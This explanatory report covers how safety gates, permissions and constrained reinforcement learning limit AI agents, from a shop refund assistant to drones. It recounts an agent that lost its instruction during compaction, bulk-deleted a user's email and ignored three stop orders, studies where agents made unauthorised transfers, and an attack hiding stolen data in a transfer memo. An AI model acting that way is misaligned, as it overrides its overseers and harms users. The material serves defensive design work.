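# Constraints and safety gates for AI agents: building them, and whether they hold over long runs and in changed conditions

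## What constraints and safety gates do when an agent acts

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action, carries it out and sees the result. Some agents fly drones or route network traffic. Others run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and act by sending emails, editing files or moving money. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, language-model agents differ from ordinary automation because the model decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a script's fixed steps.

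That freedom is the reason to use agents and also the reason to restrain them. A constraint, or limit, defines what the agent's actions or their results must not do. A safety gate is a check between a proposed action and its execution, and it can allow the action, block it, replace it or refer it to a person. The check belongs there because, as the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker explains in *Agent Safety is a Box*, a model's calculations have effects only through its tools.

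### How the loop runs

The first case is a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users. At step t, the drone reads the state Sₜ, which consists of its position, its battery level and the users' locations. It then takes an action Aₜ, such as moving or changing how it shares out bandwidth. The environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, a number that scores the immediate result, and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the next step begins.

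The policy is the agent's way of choosing an action from what it has observed. It can name one action for each state, or give a probability π(a | s) to every action a in state s. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward over time,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, a drone with a low battery does better to leave its users and recharge, even though its reward drops for a while. One continuous stretch of operation, from the start of a task to its end, is a run (or episode). For the drone, a run ends with the mission or with a flat battery.

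A language-model agent runs the same loop in text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function with particular inputs. The harness runs the function, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. The policy here is the model together with the text in its prompt, so changing the text can change the agent's behaviour without retraining.

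The text grows with every call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls before it answers, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter version. Anything the shorter version leaves out no longer affects the agent's next choice.

### A shop's payments assistant

Suppose a shop puts an agent of this kind in charge of payment queries. The shop and its figures are imaginary. The agent has tools to look up an order, email a customer and send a refund. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The model calls the lookup tool, and the harness returns the order record. The model then calls the refund tool, which sends the customer $40, and the email tool, which sends them a message. The lookup changed nothing, but the refund and the email did, and the shop cannot easily undo either.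 The agent makes 200 consequential calls like these each working day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. Its owner has three rules for it, and the simplest is that no customer gets back more than they paid.

A gate would sit between the model's request for the refund and the payment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a check that takes in the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and any scores from a judge, meaning a classifier or a second model that estimates whether the action breaks a rule. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another, always before an irreversible action goes through. After a refusal, the assistant needs a fallback action, such as stopping, asking a person or handing over to a simpler procedure.

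A gate can let a violating action through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). Ray measures misses as a share of violating proposals and false blocks as a share of permitted ones, and those two groups can differ greatly in size. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 50,000 calls in a year would break a limit. A gate with a 10% miss rate would catch 45 of them and let 5 through. If it also blocked 1% of permitted calls, it would stop about 500 pieces of legitimate work a year, or two every working day.

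*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a loss of control only when an unauthorised action changes something outside the agent. It therefore doesn't count cases where an agent considers a forbidden refund, or requests one that the gate blocks.

### Four places for a limit

The owner can put the refund rule in any of four places, or in several at once.

A rule placed in training or instructions becomes part of how the agent chooses. For the shop's assistant, the rule is an instruction in the prompt never to refund more than the customer paid. For the drone, it is a penalty in the reward, and Bista warns that the drone may learn to break the constraint anyway if the penalty is too weak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such measures as shaping "only what the agent tends to do", and the agent can still do everything it could do before.

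A designer can instead remove the forbidden action from the agent's options. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to do this for learned controllers with a shield, a safety filter that uses a model of what happens next. At every step, the shield supplies a mask that marks each action as allowed or forbidden, and the agent picks only from the allowed ones. One of the test worlds has lava to avoid and slippery tiles where the agent has a one-in-ten chance of sliding sideways, so the mask has to account for where a step might end up as well as where it is aimed. For the shop, the equivalent is a refund tool with no amount field, which can only refund the price of one order.

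A check before execution leaves the tool unchanged and tests each request. The shop's gate looks up what the customer paid and refuses any refund larger than that. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that something independent of the agent should intercept and check every tool call. Brooker puts the check in a gateway, and network controls stop the agent from sending data out of its environment by any other route. His sample rule allows a refund only when the amount is below 500.

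Permissions and budgets apply to the agent as a whole. The account that the assistant draws on might hold no more than a day's expected refunds, and its login might let it read orders but not change them. Both measures cap the damage when the refund rule fails, though neither states that rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, ties the risk an agent can introduce directly to the privileges it holds. Approvals also belong in this group. Anthropic lets users of its apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

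### What the agent can forget or misread

Of the four places, only training and instructions depend on the agent understanding the rule. Instructions are the weaker of the two because compaction can remove them.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. This arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Fortune, 2026). Her real inbox was much bigger, and in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that its size triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. The agent started deleting mail in bulk and continued through three orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

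Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the same failure across seven models. Each session contained a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it had the full history. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates for each model ranging from 0% to 59%. Chen deliberately used aggressive compaction, and gentler settings led to fewer violations. The rate was 28% when the summary was limited to 15 words and 7% when the limit was 300.

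After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database. So behaviour learned in training survives compaction fairly well, but a shop's refund rule is more vulnerable because it is particular to the shop and usually exists only as text. The rule's place in the prompt also matters. In a smaller test with three models, Chen saw no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of the prompt that the harness keeps whole, but a 50-point increase when the user gave the same rule as a standing instruction.

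Ying and colleagues tested the effect of losing a rule separately from the effect of having a chance to break it. They ran five models through simulated office tasks. In half of the runs they removed the rules from the compacted history, and in half they made a forbidden but workable action available. Every run also had a permitted way to finish the task. Each cell below gives the share of 300 runs that ended in a violation.

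| | No forbidden action on offer | Forbidden action on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still in the history | 0% | 9% |
| Rules cut out | 0% | 55% |

A follow-up tested ten other tasks. One, similar to the shop's, was to handle a customer refund without authority to transfer the money. With the rules removed and the agent under pressure to finish, it transferred the money in 48% of 25 runs. With the rules restored and everything else the same, it never did. Because the experimenters removed the rules themselves, these rates measure how agents behave once a rule is gone, not how often agents lose their rules in ordinary use.

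In the 28 runs that make up the 9%, the agent broke the rules even though it could read them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists misreading alongside forgetting among the ways long tasks fail. For example, a database agent misinterprets an ambiguous request and carries the misunderstanding through its plan and everything it then executes.

The left-hand column shows why it helps to remove actions from an agent's options, since the limit then doesn't depend on the agent remembering it. Gates and permissions have the same advantage if they sit outside the agent and cover every way it can act. The second condition is easy to overlook. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, applies only to the tool that Codex itself supplies for running commands. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

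Outside limits fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's memory. People set permissions too broadly, or check them once and never again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organization that reviewed its procurement agent's access only at launch; an attacker who broke into a minor tool in the agent's workflow could then approve payments. Gates also tend to check one action at a time. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that the guarantees from run-time checks cover only single steps or short stretches. The shop's gate has this weakness because it compares each refund with the price of the order, so it will approve the same correct refund twice unless someone has also made it keep a record of earlier refunds.

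### Errors that spread and conditions that shift

A cascade is a chain in which one error makes further errors, or failures in other systems, more likely. For example, two customers called Lee buy the same $40 kettle. One complains, and the shop's assistant refunds the other's order by mistake. Its history now records that Lee has had a refund, so when the first Lee writes again, the assistant tells her the money is on its way. She disputes the charge with her bank, which takes back the $40 and adds a fee. The shop has now paid twice and lost a customer. A rule capping each refund at the price of its order would not have prevented this, because the mistaken refund was within the limit.

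A regime change is a shift in conditions that makes the data or assumptions behind a policy or gate no longer apply. The shop's records and its refund tool both count in cents, so the kettle's price and its refund are both 4,000. Then the payment company updates the tool to count in dollars. The gate compares 4,000 with 4,000 and allows the call, and the shop refunds $4,000 for a $40 kettle, though nobody has changed the gate or the assistant. Anthropic warns that remote tools can change their behaviour at any time after a user has approved them. Yue's move from a small inbox to a large one was also a regime change, and it caused damage by triggering compaction.

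The owner cannot watch each of 50,000 consequential calls a year. Whether she can leave the assistant to work unsupervised depends on three things: how limits shape its choice of action, so that a bad refund is either never proposed or stopped at the gate; how they contain the errors that get through as calls add up over weeks and months; and whether they still hold when conditions change or demand surges.

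## Writing limits that can be enforced

The rule that no customer gets back more than they paid is clear enough to a person, but a gate cannot check it in that form. It describes how an order should end up, and a gate sees only one proposed call at a time. Four steps turn it into something checkable. The owner starts from the harm, which is that the shop loses money on an order. She traces it back to the last action that could have prevented it. That is the refund call, since after it only the customer can return the money. (Stopping an earlier action, such as looking up the order, would also prevent the loss, but it would block nearly all of the assistant's proper work.) Next she states the limit on that action: a refund of v dollars on order k may go ahead only if

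(refunds already sent on k) + v ≤ (price of k).

Finally, she lists the information the gate needs for this check. The price is in the order record, but the gate also has to keep a running total of refunds for each order so that it doesn't approve the same refund twice.

### A flag, a counter and a judgement

The owner's other two rules are that the assistant sends personal data only to approved recipients, and that it sends nothing after she revokes its access. Ray uses both as examples for an assistant that sends email and moves money, along with a daily cap on the total any one recipient can receive.

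The revocation rule needs the least. The harm is a message or payment that goes out after the owner has withdrawn permission, and the last point at which it can be stopped is the send itself. The gate stores one flag, which the owner's revocation switches on, and refuses every send while the flag is on. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses the same device for a rule that a program may send no messages once it has read a file. His diagram has two states, and reading a file moves the program from the first to the second, where sending is not permitted. The flag has to be in the gate so that it takes effect whatever the agent does. Summer Yue's orders to stop went to the agent instead.

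To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient, starting at zero each day. With a cap of $100, two refunds of $40 to the same customer bring the counter to $80. A third that day would bring it to $120, so the gate refuses it. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could enter the date itself could get a fresh allowance by entering tomorrow's. Even with a trusted clock, a customer could receive $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after.

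A cap per recipient does not limit the total, because the rule allows any number of recipients and each new one starts at zero. If the assistant pays 1,000 recipients $100 each, the shop loses $100,000 in a day even though every call was within the limit. The owner would have noticed this if she had started from a different harm, the shop paying out more than it can afford, which calls for a cap on the total as well.

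The privacy rule is harder to enforce. It is meant to stop a stranger from reading, say, a customer's home address, and the last point at which a gate can prevent that is the email call. Checking the recipient against a list is easy, but a flag or counter can't detect whether the text contains personal data, because that depends on what the text means. For example, "the green house opposite the school" may identify someone as surely as a postcode. The gate has to rely on a judge, so any violations the judge misses will get through and any harmless emails it wrongly flags will be blocked.

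Sometimes a stricter rule avoids the judgement. The owner could forbid all email to addresses that are not on the list, whatever the email contains. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but stops some behaviour that the looser one permits. The stricter rule would block little of the work of an assistant that writes only to existing customers, but most of the work of one that answers enquiries from strangers.

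The owner also has to find every action that counts as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some far from obvious, and that the rule must cover them all. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into gates for tool calls, against an attack that hid stolen data in the memo field of a $0 bank transfer. The gate blocked the transfer because the recipient was unknown, but a privacy rule that covered only the email tool would have missed it.

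There is some evidence that the difference between stored facts and judgements matters in practice. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents simulated procurement projects in which each step had to happen once, in order, and not at all if the user had cancelled it. One large model got 38% of projects entirely right when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and explicit instructions at each turn, based on a record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps, raised it to 84%. It reached 98% when a gate also refused any action that contradicted the record. The gaps shrank when the model reasoned before each turn. On another benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on recognising a cue in free text, a smaller agent did worse with a gate that enforced a model's judgement than with the conversation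 alone.

### Which limits a gate can enforce at all

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which no continuation can undo the violation. The monitor is limited to such rules because it can observe only the steps taken so far, not what the program will do later or would have done in a different run.

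A monitor can enforce ordinary access control, since the violation is the forbidden access itself. It can't enforce a rule that nobody waits forever for a shared resource, because however long someone has waited, access might still come at the next step. It also can't enforce a ban on letting outsiders infer a secret from what they can observe, because whether they can infer it depends on how the program behaves across many possible runs, and the monitor observes only one.

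A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had gone through, then release the whole sequence once it is complete and valid, much as databases treat transactions. It can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that every session in which anything happens must eventually include an audit.

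Ligatti and colleagues also found that the technique stops working when an action has to reach the outside world to have its effect. For example, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have been sent. Many of the actions that make agents useful and dangerous have this property.

Ray's Theorem 1 describes which policies a gate can enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action goes through. The gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything in a run that complies from start to finish. For any policy that permits at least one run, a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory and checks are enough to tell, for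 any history, whether the policy is still intact.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether the history would still be good with that action added, and refuses the action if not. Every history the gate allows is therefore good, and the gate never refuses an action in a compliant run.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks it, although every finite opening stretch of that run also begins a permitted run. If an agent proposes the actions of the bad run one by one, the history at every step is identical to that of a permitted run. The gate may not interfere with a permitted run, so it has to allow each action. It therefore allows the entire bad run and is not sound. A sound and transparent gate must also have enough memory to separate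 good histories from bad ones, because it already does so by what it refuses.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must let it through, because the run is permitted if a confirmation follows. But the agent may never confirm, and the payment will already have been made. An edit automaton would hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but it can't do this if the payment has to take effect as soon as the agent makes it.

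A gate can't enforce a deadline such as "confirm within an hour", even though it is a safety property, which an unconfirmed payment breaks at a definite moment. Schneider gives the reason in discussing waiting times: a monitor can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. A gate can enforce a limit counted in actions, for example that the agent does nothing else between a payment and its confirmation. The owner could also reverse the order and require the customer's confirmation before the payment. To guarantee that a confirmation email goes out, she should have the payment program send it, because a gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one.

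All of this assumes that the gate's checks are correct. The checks for the revocation rule and the daily cap can be, but the check for the privacy rule is correct only when the judge correctly identifies personal data.

### Combining counters

Before the assistant goes live, the owner wants to know whether each of her rules can ever fire, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. No tool can guarantee her an answer if the rules can use counters freely enough. Ray proves this for rule sets with two counters that can go up and down and that the rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, with the rule firing exactly when the program would halt, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. The gate can still apply the rules to each call, but the owner can't be sure that she can check them in advance.

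Ray also describes a narrower class of rules for which the check always finishes. In this class, counters only go up, the rules compare them with fixed numbers and not with each other, and one recipient's counter has no effect on another's. The checker can treat all values above a cap as the same, because a counter that has passed its cap never comes back down. It needs to examine only one recipient, because they all work alike. The check may still be slow for complicated rules, but it uses a manageable amount of memory.

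A rule writer can meet these conditions by starting a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one, not subtracting from a counter when a customer sends money back, and avoiding rules that compare two counters, such as "total refunds may not exceed total sales". The daily cap and the revocation rule already fit. The shop's refund rule doesn't quite fit, because the price it compares against varies from order to order. It would fit if the shop used the refund tool with no amount field, since the rule would then be "at most one refund per order", which is a counter with a fixed limit of one.

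### Rules compiled from documents

Someone can write the shop's three rules by hand in an afternoon, but an airline has a policy manual, and several groups now use language models to turn such documents into rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives a small example from an in-car assistant, whose policy requires it to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The compiled rule specifies which tool reads the window positions, which fields to check, the threshold of 20, and the call that closes a window. With the four windows at 25, 100, 0 and 10% open, the rule requires closing the first two.

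Longer documents are harder to turn into enforceable rules. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though they rate the certainty of most of their review's main findings as very low. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote access rules from 200 written requirements, and a result counted as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy. The model succeeded in 132 cases when it wrote the rules directly, and in 178 when the system first broke each requirement into small conditions for a reviewer (a person or another model) to approve, then used a solver to check the finished policy against them.

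Enforcement software can accept rules that are wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the software accepted every statement the compiler produced, but it could not check conditions. One version of the output therefore granted conditional permissions whether or not their conditions were met. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions gave more access than the written policy allowed.

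Yu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They compiled the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into rules, and found structural defects in 37% of the airline's candidate rules and 13% of the retailer's. For example, "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the user's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. With all the researchers' checks switched off, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the retailer's 5 could not work at all. A stronger model still produced an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

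Those defects are easy to detect, because a program can compare each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. A rule that works but has the wrong meaning is harder to catch. A telecom company's instruction said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but the researchers caught it by replaying recorded conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

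With the checks in place, the compiled rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded 47.6% of the time under 10 compiled rules and 42.8% under 16 handwritten rules. Compiling the rules instead of writing them by hand did not lower task success here, though with only 50 tasks the comparison is rough.

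The hand-written rules had errors too. An audit found that the retailer's set overlooked refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. The compiled set had no rule for either, and these accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that got through. Both airline sets also blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets, which the policy allows. Since people also get rules wrong, the reason for a shop with three rules to write them by hand is that the owner can read each one and see what it does. For a long manual, compiling seems a reasonable way to produce a first draft, provided that someone compares the result with the manual clause by clause, since a missing rule produces no error message.

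### Testing a finished rule

Whoever wrote the rule, the owner can put it through the same test. For the $100 daily cap it goes like this:

1. Name the call that breaks the rule. Here it is the third $40 refund to one customer in a day. If there is no such call, as with the payment that is "eventually" confirmed, a gate can't enforce the rule.
2. Trace each fact to a source that the agent cannot write to. The day comes from the clock and the running total from completed payments. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer counts for nothing.
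3. Find a call that the rule allows and one that it blocks. Vatsa and colleagues automate this for each small condition, but for rate limits their check confirms only that the rule names a counter and a threshold. Someone still has to run the three refunds in sequence and see that the third one fails.
4. Replay past work and look at what the rule would have refused. Yu and colleagues flag a rule for repair if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. A shop would want to look into far lower rates than that.
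5. Load all the rules together. A call goes ahead only if every rule allows it, so adding a rule never loosens another, but two rules can jam. If one requires an email to the customer before any refund and another requires the refund before any email, each is fine alone and together they block both. Yu and colleagues' structural checks look at one rule at a time and would miss this.

A rule can pass all five and still not match what its author meant. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download her new album. If the compiler reads "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether the rules match the intended meaning, but that model can also be mistaken. The shop's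 privacy rule can go wrong in the same way. If "approved recipient" means any address in the customer records, the gate will let the assistant email one Lee's home address to the other. The owner has to notice that she meant the address on that order.

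## Training limits into the agent's policy

A gate acts on what the agent has already proposed. Training acts earlier, by making a bad proposal less likely, and it also suits limits that no single action breaks, such as a ceiling on average wear to a machine. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a second score to the loop of states, actions and rewards. After each action the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. For the drone that serves as a flying base station, the cost might be 1 for every step inside a no-fly zone and 0 otherwise. The task is then to find the policy π that

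maximises J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d.

Rₜ and Cₜ are the reward and cost that follow the t-th action, γ is the discount on later steps, and d is the limit, which the designer chooses. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Runs differ because the starting state varies, the policy may choose actions at random, and an action a in state s leads to a new state s′ only with probability P(s′ | s, a), which the designer usually doesn't know. The examples below don't discount costs, so a run's cost is the sum of the costs at each step.

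### A penalty that adjusts itself

The obvious approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. A fixed penalty did about as well as their own constrained method once they had the right weight. But the right weight varied a lot between tasks, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance. In their drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

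The Lagrangian method lets the weight, called the multiplier λ, change during training:

1. Train the policy for a while on the adjusted reward R − λC. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, this turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost per run.
3. Update the multiplier: new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)), where η is a step size. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward violations.
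4. Go back to the first step with the new λ.

Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.5, η is 0.1, and the drone averages 3 steps per run in the no-fly zone, where the limit is 1. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.7. Suppose also that the zone is a shortcut, and each step in it earns an extra 0.65 in reward. At λ = 0.5, each step gains 0.15 after the penalty, so the drone takes the shortcut. At λ = 0.7, each step loses 0.05, so the drone learns to go round.

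Its measured cost then drops to 0, and the next update lowers λ to 0.6. The shortcut becomes worthwhile again, the cost returns to 3, and λ goes to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6, and the cycle repeats. The costs in the cycle are 3, 0 and 0, which average exactly 1, yet no policy in it has a cost of 1. Real policies change more gradually, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe similar swings and overshooting, which lead to violations during training. They add two terms to the update. One responds to the current excess and damps the swings, and the other responds to the trend in cost, so that λ can rise before the policy crosses the limit. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between this method and a plain Lagrangian one on its own tasks, even after a good deal of tuning.

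The Lagrangian method converges to the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data, but with neural networks and finite data it may produce a policy whose average cost is above the limit.

### Smaller steps, and the field since

Achiam and colleagues wanted each intermediate policy to stay near the limit as well, because a robot that learns in a factory can hurt someone before its training ends. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), considers only policies close to the current one, for which recent data still predict reward and cost fairly well. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within d. If no nearby policy meets that limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost regardless of the reward.

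They also proved that one update can't take the expected cost above

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the permitted step and ε is the most that the new policy's choice in any one state changes the expected later cost. The formula makes clear why small steps help, but it promises little in practice. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost 140 above the limit. A drone that pays at most 1 per step can't reach a discounted total above 100 whatever it does.

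Nearly a decade later, no method is clearly best. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with an average-cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a common version of the method above, stayed within the limit in 96% of the 24 settings but had the best reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty towards a ceiling, had the best safe reward in eight settings but stayed within the limit in only 71%. A fixed penalty stayed within the limit in half. I wouldn't rely much on the exact ranking, because changing one general training setting more than doubled the reward of three methods on one task and moved them ahead of the previous leader.

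Results also depend on the kind of task. On operations research problems, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found the steadiest trade-offs with CPO and two related methods. In the squatting task, Mestres and colleagues' newer method beat CPO on both safety and reward. Its policies also worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without retraining, although the experiments did not meet all the conditions of the team's proofs.

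### What an average leaves open

With a limit of d = 1, a policy whose cost is 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other satisfies the limit, because its average cost is 100/100 = 1. The multiplier doesn't change either, because the measured average cost minus the limit is zero. A policy with a cost of exactly 1 in every run would produce the same update.

The limit guarantees that, over many runs, the total cost will average about 1 per run or less. Since costs are never negative, at most 1% of runs can have a total cost of 100 or more. That may be all a designer needs for battery wear or bandwidth, but it is much less reassuring if a cost of 100 means that the drone has spent 100 steps over an airport.

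*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measured how far a policy's worst runs can exceed its cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25, running each policy 100 times and averaging the cost of its ten worst runs. That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the figures partly reflect failed training. But on one task, CPO's policies met the limit with an average cost of 19, and their worst tenth of runs still averaged 139.

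### Stricter limits and what they cost

A designer who cares about individual runs can write the limit differently. The table applies four versions of the limit to the policy with one bad run in 100.

| Form of limit | Requirement | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost of at most 1 | Passes, at 1 |
| Chance | At most 1% of runs contain a violation | Passes, at 1% |
| Tail risk | Worst 10% of runs cost at most 1 on average | Fails, at 10 |
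| Zero violation | No run contains a violation | Fails |

A chance constraint limits how many runs go wrong, regardless of how badly, so the policy in the table would still pass if its bad run had a cost of 10,000. Training on such a constraint directly is also hard because each run shows only whether a violation occurred, and Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall training. They limited the average cost per run instead. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this average is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it at or below 0.01 guarantees at most a 1% chance of violation. The substitute demands more caution than the original constraint. The policy in the table meets the 1% chance limit, but its average cost is a hundred times too high for the substitute.

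A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk. Here the worst tenth of the 100 runs consists of one run at 100 and nine at 0, which average 10. The same Lagrangian update works with this average in place of the mean over all runs, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that it never raises λ by less than the mean would. In this example λ would rise by 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, whereas using the mean left it unchanged. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a tail limit also implies a chance limit, because if the worst tenth of runs average no more than the limit, at most a tenth of runs can exceed it.

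How much reward an agent loses when training limits the safety cost of its worst runs seems to depend on whether the task has a good safe solution that the agent can find reliably. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming's tail-limited policy earned a reward of 2,868, with zero safety cost in its worst tenth of runs. A standard Lagrangian method earned 3,255 on average, but its results varied widely between training runs and its worst tenth had a safety cost of 597. On a navigation course full of hazards, all four ways they tried of tightening the limit drove the reward towards zero, and the worst tenth still had a safety cost above 130, against a limit of 25. Tail control worked only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of hazards from other differences between the two kinds of task.

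A limit of zero violations (d = 0) is the strictest. The measured cost can never fall below it, so a Lagrangian multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, it cannot come back down. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows that CPO has a different problem. Suppose the agent can reach the reward only through a state where one action is safe and another is costly. As long as the policy sometimes picks the costly action there, visiting the state more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes visits more likely, even though the agent could have learned to go there and act safely. SB-TRPO requires only part of the largest cost reduction available at each update, normally three quarters, which leaves room to improve the reward as well.

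On one hard navigation task, with all methods set to a limit of zero, 68% of runs by Wagner and colleagues' policy were free of violations. Its reward was 1.6, counting runs with a violation as zero. A method derived from CPO reached 88% but with a reward of −2.2, so it was safer but failed at the task. No method came near perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

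*Saute RL* reports a more favourable result. It adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. In a driving task, the score fell only from 2.96 to 2.81, while the 99th-percentile cost fell from 68 to 0. But Tetteh and Fleming's four attempts with the same idea were among the failures on the hazard course, and in *CRAX* a version of it kept even the average cost within the limit in only a quarter of settings.

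### Setting a probability to zero

Action masking limits which actions the agent can pick, whereas all these methods change what it learns to prefer. Once a shield's check has marked the forbidden actions, the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Say the drone's policy gives 0.6 to flying straight on, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right, and straight on leads into the no-fly zone. After masking, the probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the drone can't fly straight on, however strongly the policy favours it.

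A finite penalty is weaker. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), a study in which trained limits often failed on new patients, describes an insulin adviser that subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of a risky action's probability. A penalty of 5 multiplies the probability by about 0.0067 before rescaling. In the drone example, this would reduce the probability of flying straight on from 60% to 1%. A finite penalty has the least effect when the policy most strongly favors the forbidden action. If the probability of flying straight on had been 99.9%, the same penalty would reduce it only to 87%.

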